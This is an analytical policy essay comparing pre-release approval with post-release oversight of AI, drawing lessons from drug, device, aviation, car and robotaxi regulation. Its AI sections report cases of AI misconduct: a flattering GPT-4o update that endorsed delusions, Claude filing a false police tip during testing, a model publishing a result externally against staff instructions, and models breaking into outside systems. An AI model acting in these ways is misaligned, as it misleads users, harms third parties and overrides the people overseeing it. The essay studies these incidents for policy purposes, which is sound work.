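Many American companies already use Chinese AI models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China reported that companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. Airbnb's own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and the company, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. It could drop most of them almost immediately, but it estimated that replacing one would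 take six months. Anysphere built Composer 2, a leading model for its Cursor coding platform, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out.

Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had not signed a contract with any Chinese developer or paid one. This makes the usual approval rule hard to apply, because there is no sale for a regulator to block. It may also be hard to establish which model a copy came from once someone has adapted and renamed it.

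The chairs' findings do not show that approval drives companies abroad, because the United States had no general approval requirement when these companies made their choices. Price and flexibility were enough to draw them to foreign models. Requiring approval would delay American models and make them somewhat more expensive, which would presumably strengthen the existing shift. The chairs want more control over Chinese models rather than less control over American ones. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, and they propose an "AI bill of materials" to show buyers which models a product contains.

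The American government cannot license a developer in Beijing, but it can partly remedy this by telling American clinics and banks to use only approved models for certain tasks, wherever the models come from. Respectable businesses would mostly obey, but criminals would not, and in their case the objection is hard to answer. The chairs' report describes a model that the Chinese company Zhipu released openly. In September 2026 an American developer found that the model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier as too dangerous. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

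Holding back the American model may still have been worthwhile, because defenders could use the five months to repair software. But it delayed the threat without removing it. The same limit applies to any national rule about attackers, including rules for oversight after release, because a government that can't stop people from downloading a foreign model is even less able to recall it.

### A certificate in court

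Depp warns that federal approval might take away an injured person's right to sue. American law on medical products shows how this can happen and how a legislature can prevent it.

A Medtronic catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery. The FDA had approved the design before it went on sale, in a type of review that took the agency an average of 1,200 hours. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that Riegel and his wife could not sue under state law over the design or labelling, because a clause in the 1976 law on medical devices forbids states to impose safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court said a legislature might want such a clause because a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, and so may demand a design that is safer but less effective than the one experts chose.

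A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, a drug company made nearly the same argument to the U.S. Supreme Court and lost. Diana Levine had lost part of an arm after an injection of the company's anti-nausea drug, which had an FDA-approved label, and the Court let her keep her $6.7 million award. It held that the company remained responsible for its label at all times, and FDA rules allowed the company to strengthen the warning without waiting for permission. Congress had never written a clause for drugs like the one for devices. Justice Stevens took that silence over 70 years as strong evidence that Congress did not intend FDA oversight to be the only protection, as JURIST's *Supreme Court rules state law not preempted in drug labeling case* (2009) reported.

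So approval by itself does not protect a company from lawsuits, and Congress could say in an AI law that certified developers can still be sued. Depp wants the law to say at least that passing a federal evaluation is no automatic defence. Whether the company is allowed to change its product also matters. He describes later cases in which makers of generic drugs escaped similar claims because federal law required them to copy the brand-name label. A patient's right to sue could depend on whether the pharmacist supplied the brand-name drug or the generic. If an AI regulator had to approve every change to a model, developers could argue that they were not allowed to fix the fault that hurt someone. Letting them add safeguards without prior approval would speed up repairs and weaken that defence.

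Lawsuits also produce evidence. Concurring in *Wyeth v. Levine*, Breyer (2009) observed that state lawsuits sometimes help the FDA "uncover unknown drug hazards". An early review of an AI system will miss some hazards, and the people those hazards injure will often be the first to know. If the certificate also bars them from suing, the regulator loses one way it might have learned of those hazards.

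## How does oversight after release work, and where does it fail?

A lawsuit exposes a hazard only after it has harmed someone. Iterative oversight is supposed to find hazards sooner, while few people are using a system, and to get them fixed in days. The company releases the system in stages, monitors it, and reports incidents. After an investigation, the company corrects or withdraws the system, and the authority changes its rules for the next system.

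### One fault, from first release to new rule

In Gans's model of learning by use, harms are discovered automatically once enough people have the system. In practice, several people have to act before a harm is discovered, as the borrowed-phone fault in the medical assistant shows.

Suppose the company opens the assistant to 2,000 patients, then 20,000, then 200,000, then everyone. Before each stage, it should write down what it expects to learn and what result would stop the expansion, because a bad result is easy to explain away once the next clinics are waiting. The authority needs a copy of that plan to check later whether the company followed it.

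Monitoring requires matching the company's conversations with the clinics' medical histories, because neither the company nor the clinics can otherwise see that an answer injured someone. They need patients' permission to match the records, and they have to set up the matching before the release.

Next, a parent must realise that the dose was wrong and know where to report it. Suppose, as before, that the fault gives one user in 10,000 a dangerous answer, but that parents report only one case in ten. The stage with 20,000 patients has an 86 per cent chance of including a dangerous answer but only an 18 per cent chance of producing a report. The company needs 200,000 patients to have an 86 per cent chance of hearing about the fault, and by then about 20 will have had a dangerous answer. If parents reported every case, the company could learn as much from a release one-tenth the size, which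 would put far fewer patients at risk.

An investigator then tries to reproduce the error, using the same model version, stored memory and clinic settings. The investigator also needs to know how many people use the assistant, since ten reports from 20,000 patients are much more worrying than ten from a million. If the company blames the parent, the authority needs a legal right to see these records for itself.

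The company can now switch off the memory. If it refuses, the authority orders it to restrict or withdraw the assistant. The clinics have to hear about the change quickly and need another way to answer patients in the meantime.

Finally, the authority adds a borrowed-phone test to its requirements for every medical assistant. If it skips this step, each rival company will discover the same fault on its own patients. Even excellent monitoring by one company therefore cannot fully replace a public authority that receives reports from all of them.

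### The case for learning from releases

OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. In 2019 the company at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes that decision to an older view that transformative AI would arrive in one sudden jump and that earlier systems could teach people little about it. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. It believes the best way to make the next system safe is to study how people use the current one, and that releasing each system gives society time to adapt while the stakes are still fairly low.

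The argument is strong if each step is small. If the next model has a new ability, experience with the current one may be misleading. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive". It also expects that some future models may be too risky for general release, in which case it might limit them to trusted users or release only what the AI produces. For example, a model that designs medicines could stay in a laboratory while the medicines went to trial.

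Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected instead that the document tilted the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). Gradual progress makes releases more informative, but it does not settle how much evidence of danger should stop a release. A company could release its models in small steps and still hold one back because its testers were uneasy.

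OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a release that began with the company's own staff. A model built to work alone for long periods took unwanted actions that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of each one separately, and then restored limited access. Staff found these faults before any customer had the model, but the model had published a result on a public website after staff told it to share the result only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the idea and used it. The incident did no obvious damage, but it shows that a model released only to staff can still affect people outside the company if it has access to the outside world.

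### The case for resilience

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, which means preparing in advance so that harm is less severe when it occurs. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, which obstructs a would-be bioterrorist whether the plan came from a chatbot or a textbook.

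Narayanan and Kapoor, like Depp, think that rules applied before release won't work well because AI's risks are too hard to identify in advance. They also expect licensing to fail in practice, because many organisations already know how to build capable models. If licensing leaves only a few models on the market, a flaw in one of them affects every product built on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think experts will probably go on disagreeing about whether AI could escape human control, so they recommend starting with measures that help either way, such as incident reporting, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They also favour open-weight releases as a way to spread defences and competition, but concede that such releases could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would therefore proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

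A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) restated the argument in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They point out that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption, so misuse may come much faster than AI's effects on jobs. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted hacking. They accept that voluntary testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare, but they think holding back a model gains a few months at most before others catch up. That fits the five months between Mythos Preview and Zhipu's comparable model.

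Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan's most damaging admission is that the US federal government is not known for its competence at such tasks. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support. An authority deciding about a model today therefore has to go by the defences that exist, which are much weaker than the ones they recommend.

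### Five days of flattery

The best-documented success of correction after release involves an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of it. Before the launch, the update did well in automated tests, and a small group of ordinary users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for launch measured flattery, although avoiding it was one of OpenAI's written principles for the model. OpenAI relied on the favorable test results and user feedback, and launched the update despite the expert testers' concerns.

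The GPT‑4o update began reaching users on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and everyone had it by Friday. People soon noticed ChatGPT praising almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of it supporting delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was therefore removed about two days after OpenAI recognised the fault and about five days after the release began. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

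The small trial had failed because it measured whether users liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. A larger trial of the same kind would not have fixed this, because it would only have measured users' approval more precisely. Training had a similar weakness, since the company had begun rewarding the model for answers that earned a thumbs-up. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the reward that had been limiting flattery.

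The public did better because absurd praise is easy to recognise and funny to share. People have no reason to complain when the chatbot quietly confirms their delusions, so a subtler form of the same fault might have lasted for months.

OpenAI also completed the last step of the cycle by adding tests for flattery and deciding that faults in a model's behaviour could block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. However, no authority took part in this. The company had the logs, a working earlier version to restore, and a strong commercial reason to act quickly. Those advantages are missing when a fault is profitable or the company would rather not know about it.

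### Eighty-one days in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic was already selling, filled in a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying its instructions banned destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions".

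According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, just over ten weeks after it was sent. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October, which brought the total delay to 81 days. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. This is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, because a filter meant for ordinary spam kept an AI's false tip from reaching detectives. But it also meant that no detective read the tip and asked where it had come from. A defence that prevents harm can hide the fault that would have caused it, unless someone reviews what was blocked.

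Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases, including some on government websites, and describes their real-world effect as minimal. The company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. That is a serious correction, but Anthropic was well placed to detect the incident quickly because it was running the test itself and kept a record that it was free to read. It will usually know much less about what Claude does inside a customer's own software.

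Other cases took even longer to discover. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Two of the three had not noticed, according to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026). Anthropic's first search of its records missed a fourth incident, from January. The company found it in August while gathering records to share with an outside evaluator (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

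Public counts of AI incidents therefore probably leave out a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar criticism of the AI Incident Database, which draws its cases from news reports, because journalists cover only some kinds of harm. A rising count may mean that AI is doing more harm or that more reporters are looking for it.

### When the states sue

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as the claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, when it was harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. The states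 also cite the way some OpenAI models flattered users as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent. Iowa adds a claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

No court has yet ruled on these claims. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). In August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards and parental controls.

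If the allegations are true, this part of the oversight cycle was very slow. The first state suit came three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a judgment may take several more years. In 2023, states sued Meta over harms to children, and a settlement came only in August 2026.

Part of the delay arises because it is hard to show what a chatbot caused. The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 45,000 people in a group of 500 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised the rate by 5 per cent, more than 2,000 additional people would die each year, but counting deaths among users could not identify them. A court can examine one person's conversations in detail, which may provide convincing evidence about that person but little about how common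 the harm is.

Lawsuits have one advantage over voluntary reporting, because a court can order a company to hand over its logs and internal warnings. Bernard and Hendrix note that the complaints already draw on accounts from whistleblowers. But when a case rests on a company's false claims of safety, companies can easily reduce their legal exposure by promising less and leaving the product as it is.

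### What companies must report, and when

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers only deaths and injuries resulting from loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The flattering update and the Philadelphia tip would almost certainly fall outside this definition.

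New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, explains that the act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. If both laws had covered the Philadelphia tip and required notice to the police, Anthropic, which took nine days, would have met California's deadline and missed New York's. Neither deadline would have shortened the ten weeks before that, since a company cannot report something it has not noticed. Reporting deadlines alone do not make a company look for problems, but the EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to monitor them in use.

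Reporting requirements may discourage a company from looking for incidents. A company that searches its records thoroughly will have more incidents to report than one that searches carelessly, and will look worse to the public. An authority can reduce this problem by penalising companies much more heavily for reporting late or hiding incidents than for the incidents themselves.

Outside auditors could also check how well a company searches for faults. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes an Illinois statute as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could plant a few known faults in a company's test records and measure how long its staff take to find them. An audit limited to one prescribed statistic, like New York City's hiring audits, would not test the company's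 ability to find faults. A yearly audit may also examine a model that customers have already stopped using.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using much older powers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the commission was seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry, so it did not have to wait for Congress to define a frontier model or a critical incident. That breadth is useful for harms that nobody listed in advance. But in this kind of investigation the commission examines past conduct, and companies learn what it considers unfair only when it accuses one of them.

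### Which harms suit this approach

Oversight after release works best when people can see a harm, trace it to a particular system, stop it before it spreads, and reverse it. AI harms differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

| Harm | Can people see it? | Can they trace it to the system? | Does it stay small? | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update | Yes, within days | Yes, to one update | No; every user had it by the second day | The update, yes; its effect on a user, not always |
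| Wrong dose from the medical assistant | If someone checks the dose | Usually, from the conversation | Yes, in a small release | The fault, yes; an injury, not always |
| Chatbot feeding a user's delusions | Often only in private conversations | Open to dispute | One user at a time, but possibly very many users | Sometimes |
| False tip to the police | Only if someone searches the records | Yes, once found | Yes, one form | Yes |
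| Help with making a contagious virus | Perhaps only when people fall ill | Rarely | No | No |

The company has the most control over how far a harm spreads. OpenAI took its flattering update from a small trial to every user in two days. If it had limited the update to 5 per cent of users for the first week, about 25 million people would have had it, which is still enough for complaints to appear.

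A staged release can also make harms easier to trace. If 40 clinics want the medical assistant, the company could draw lots to decide which 20 get it first, then compare missed strokes between the two groups. Releasing it first to the most eager clinics is simpler, but those clinics may have better doctors or healthier patients, so a difference in missed strokes would be hard to interpret. Drawing lots also suits slow harms that produce no single incident to report, such as the loss of critical thinking that the attorneys general mention. It is useless for a contagious virus, because detecting the harm would mean letting an outbreak happen.

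Even a harm that meets every condition in the table will continue if no one can make the company act. Under SB 53, incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the state's attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. The statute does not let either office order a model off the market, so California could learn of a dangerous model within 15 days and still have to persuade its maker to withdraw it, or find another law under which a court would order the withdrawal.

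## What happened when other industries made this choice?

California has more power over driverless taxis than over frontier models. On 24 October 2023, its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits of Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, forcing it to stop running driverless cars in the state that day. Other industries have had rules like this for much longer, and they vary widely in how much they rely on checks before sale and how much on oversight afterwards.

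| Industry | Before sale | After sale |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines (US) | The FDA reviews trials on people and must approve the drug | Side-effect reports, follow-up studies, new warnings, withdrawal |
| AI-enabled medical devices (US) | The maker usually shows that the device is equivalent to one already on sale | Reports of injuries and malfunctions, recalls |
| Airliners (US) | The FAA certifies the design but delegates many checks to the maker's staff | Crash investigations, compulsory repairs, grounding |
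| Cars (US) | The maker certifies that its own cars are safe | Government tests of cars on sale, complaints, recalls |
| Cars (EU) | A national authority approves each type of car | Tests of cars on sale, recalls, fines |
| Driverless taxis (California) | The state issues permits in steps | Crash reports, suspension |
| Computer security products | A government body or licensed laboratory evaluates one version | Security updates, which the original evaluation does not cover |

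### Medicines

A company that wants to try a new drug on people first sends the FDA its animal results, and the agency has 30 days to object. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, describes the three phases of trials that follow. Phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people for several months, mainly to find out how much of it the body can tolerate, and about 70 per cent of drugs go on to the next phase. Phase 2 lasts up to two years and involves up to several hundred patients, and about a third of drugs pass. Phase 3 lasts one to four years and involves 300 to 3,000 patients, and 25 to 30 per cent pass. Multiplying these shares gives about six in every 100 drugs that enter trials and pass all three phases.

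Drug approval already includes a staged release, in which volunteers take the drug under doctors' supervision before it goes on sale. These trials still miss rare harms. By the 3/n rule, a side effect that none of 3,000 trial patients suffers could injure up to 1,000 of every million people who take the drug.

The best-known success of drug approval is the FDA's rejection of thalidomide. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the agency, received an application to sell the drug, which was already available in dozens of countries. The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* recounts that she rejected the application, despite constant pressure from the company, because the evidence of safety was inadequate. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of babies.

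This case supports demanding evidence before the risks are known, because Kelsey did not have to name the harm to refuse the drug. But doctors discovered the harm in countries that had allowed the drug, so American families were spared partly because families elsewhere had been exposed. If every country had refused it, the company would have had to do more tests, and those might still have missed the effect on pregnancies.

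*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) tracked all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32 per cent) had a new safety problem serious enough to lead to the agency's strongest type of warning, a safety notice or withdrawal. The first such event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only three drugs were withdrawn. This may be because the trials had already screened out nearly all the drugs that did more harm than good, or because the FDA rarely removes a drug once people are taking it.

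Drugs that the FDA approved just before its review deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others. Yet drugs that it reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as those that took longer, so speed alone does not seem to be the problem. Reviewers may finish easy cases quickly but feel pressure to settle hard ones as the deadline approaches. Any AI law that gives a regulator a fixed number of days could create the same pressure.

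### Approve now, confirm later

Since 1992, the FDA has also been able to grant "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious diseases. It accepts an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and requires the company to run a trial afterwards to confirm that patients do better. This is the closest equivalent in medicine to releasing a product while its evidence is incomplete.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, received cancer drugs early in this way from 2012 to 2020 and gained about 76,000 years of life in total. Three of the 90 approved uses accounted for 68 per cent of that gain. Fewer than half of the patients took a drug for a use in which it has been shown to lengthen life, and 17 per cent took one for a use that later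 lost its approval. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

These figures support both sides. A stricter rule would have delayed every drug, including the three great successes, and nobody could have been sure in advance which drugs those would be. But most patients faced a new drug's side effects without living longer, and many probably did not realise how weak the evidence was.

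The bargain also depends on the company doing the second trial. Ronnebaum (2026), in *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, reviewed approvals from 1992 to 2025 for the consultancy Precision AQ. Companies had confirmed the benefit in 60 per cent of approvals, were still running trials for 26 per cent, and had lost or given up the other 14 per cent. "Confirmed" can overstate the benefit, since Naci and colleagues cite a finding that drugs lengthened patients' lives in only 20 per cent of the cancer uses the FDA had counted as confirmed by 2017.

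Many of the trials are late. The medical news site HCPLive reported on a study of 100 trials that companies had finished, or should have finished, by September 2021. Of these, 54 missed their deadlines. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, found 35 approvals with overdue trials in May 2022, four of them more than five years late. Public insurance had spent more than $18 billion on these drugs in four years.

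Once a drug is on sale, the FDA loses much of its leverage, and finishing the trial can only put the company's earnings at risk. Patients also have less reason to join a trial that may give them a placebo when a doctor can prescribe the drug.

In 2022 Congress let the FDA require the second trial to be under way before it grants approval. Companies must also report their progress about every 180 days, according to the FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025*. *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* (Dardouri and DiStefano, 2026) still found 24 overdue requirements in January 2026, but half were less than about five months late. The inspector general counted approvals rather than requirements, so comparing the two figures cannot show how much the law has helped.

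Follow-up studies run late for ordinary approvals too. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, describes Tavneos, which treats a group of rare autoimmune diseases. The FDA approved it in 2021 against the advice of some of its own experts, who thought the safety data too limited, and told the maker to study 300 more patients. By the autumn of 2025 the study had enrolled 21. The FDA had wanted the study to measure liver damage, among other harms, but learned of the problem from injured patients instead. It identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused, and in April 2026 it proposed to withdraw its approval. Hilzenrath's analysis of FDA data found hundreds of other follow-up studies behind schedule.

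These studies matter more as drugs are approved on less evidence. In its guide, the FDA tells companies to submit two large controlled trials, but *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that since 2017 new drugs have most often been approved on one study.

Requiring companies to look for harm does seem to uncover more of it. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 cancer drugs, 36 of which later received new warnings or other safety actions. Of the 13 drugs whose makers the FDA had told to examine safety in the confirmatory trial, 12 received one, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for these checks mainly when it already had doubts, which could also explain the difference.

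Conditional approval would also be difficult for AI because a frontier model is out of date within about a year. Among drugs that received accelerated approval since 2015 and whose benefit was later confirmed, the median wait for confirmation was almost three years. An AI developer could promise a three-year study in good faith, but the model would no longer be in use when the results arrived.

### Medical devices that contain AI

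The FDA already decides whether some AI products may go on sale. It has cleared about a thousand medical devices that use AI, many of which help doctors read scans. Nearly all went through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker does not have to test the new device on patients first.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to the FDA's recall records. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3 per cent), some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of the recalls. Of all the recalls, 43 per cent came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Only about 3.4 per cent of the 950 devices were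 recalled in their first year.

The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on patients or their past records. This suggests that a fairly cheap check before sale would have caught some of the faults. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), a newer study of 903 devices, supports this only weakly. It found that devices with no information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the rate of recall, but the plausible range, from 0.84 to 3.52, includes no difference.

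Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a maker recalls a device only after someone notices a fault. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors press these companies to launch too soon. The gap may equally arise because the companies have more devices in use and more staff reading complaints, while a small firm's faulty product goes on misreading scans in a few hospitals without anyone noticing.

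These devices are much narrower than a general-purpose model, so their recall rate is weak evidence of how often such a model would go wrong. The 510(k) procedure is a closer parallel. An AI regulator short of staff would be tempted to approve each new model because it resembled the last one. Each change might look small, but after ten approvals the regulator would be relying on tests of a model that nobody had used for years.

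### Aircraft

US passenger airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person. Certification is part of the reason, along with pilot training, air traffic control and independent investigators who publish the cause of every serious accident.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the main exception to certification's good record. Boeing had put larger engines on a 1960s design, which changed how the aircraft handled in steep climbs, so it added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On each flight, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

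Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a malfunction as a familiar problem and correct it within about four seconds. But the pilots' manual did not mention MCAS, and the faulty sensor set off several other alarms. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012. Boeing also made the software several times more powerful late in development, and some of the FAA staff assessing it never learned of the change.

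Since 2005, the FAA has delegated the testing and certification of many parts to manufacturers, as Henry and colleagues note. Company employees do this work on the FAA's behalf. According to the House committee, some of them knew about the simulator result and did not tell the agency.

The FAA has a good reason to delegate to Boeing, which employs far more people who understand a 737 than the agency could. AI companies have an even greater advantage in expertise over any government, so an AI regulator would probably delegate too. It could leave routine measurements to the company and itself check the assumptions that everything else depends on, especially those about how people will behave. For the medical assistant, one such assumption is that a doctor will catch a wrong dose.

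Oversight after release also failed. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a repair the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft, but it decided to warn pilots and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. By the time the FAA grounded the MAX, most other countries had already done so.

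Henry and colleagues suggest that regulators can certify aircraft fairly leniently because manufacturers face heavy liability if something goes wrong. The MAX is a hard case for this view. Boeing could expect to pay billions of dollars for a crash, and later did, but that prospect did not make its engineers question the four-second assumption.

### Cars

An American carmaker certifies that its own cars meet federal safety standards and does not need the government's safety approval before selling a new model. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then buys some cars to test, collects complaints, and can order a recall. In the European Union, a carmaker must get type approval before selling a new model. A national authority examines a sample of the model, usually with help from a test laboratory that the carmaker pays. One approval is valid in every member state.

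Road death rates are a poor measure of what type approval achieves. In 2024 about 45 people per million died on EU roads, compared with about 115 per million in the United States, but Americans also drive much further, in heavier vehicles and on differently designed roads. We can learn more about the two systems from individual failures.

Self-certification failed at General Motors, which sold cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Some employees knew of the problem for about a decade before the company began recalling the cars in 2014. The federal regulator, NHTSA, received complaints and crash reports during those years but did not connect them. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

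Type approval failed to catch Volkswagen's emissions defeat devices. The cars passed the official European tests for years, and they also passed in the United States, where cars need approval before sale for emissions but not for safety. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Approval in advance offered little protection against a company that knew exactly what the test would be. Since 2020, EU rules have required more checks on cars already on sale and allowed fines of up to €30,000 a car. Europe has thus moved some way towards the American approach while keeping approval.

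Cars now also get software recalls, which are much closer to the way AI systems are fixed. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars to add safeguards to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and sent most of them the repair over the internet. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was good enough, because crashes had continued. An AI company can update a model on its own servers just as quickly, but someone still has to check whether the update worked.

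### Driverless taxis

California introduces driverless taxis in stages. The DMV issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for general deployment. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to sell rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials objected that stalled cars were blocking fire engines.

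On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software had misjudged the type of collision, so the car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had not shown officials the video of the dragging at their first meeting, which Cruise disputed. The company later admitted filing a false report about the crash with NHTSA, and GM stopped funding its taxis in December 2024.

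California's suspension of Cruise's permit took effect immediately because Cruise could not operate without it. Waymo kept its own permits, so the state could act against one company without closing the industry. The weakness was that California depended on Cruise to tell it what had happened. Years of staged testing had also not prepared the software to handle a pedestrian trapped under a car.

Waymo's record since then is the best evidence for releasing a risky technology in stages. Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, reported in 2025 that its cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver and had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. That is too few miles to show whether the cars also have a lower death rate. About 1.26 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so by the 3/n rule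 a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is lower.

A good average safety record can also hide a particular fault. In the autumn of 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, counted about twenty times that Waymo cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus. Cameras on the buses recorded the violations, which injury figures would not have shown because nobody was hurt. Waymo changed its software and in December recalled its fleet, but the district recorded further violations after the first repair. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

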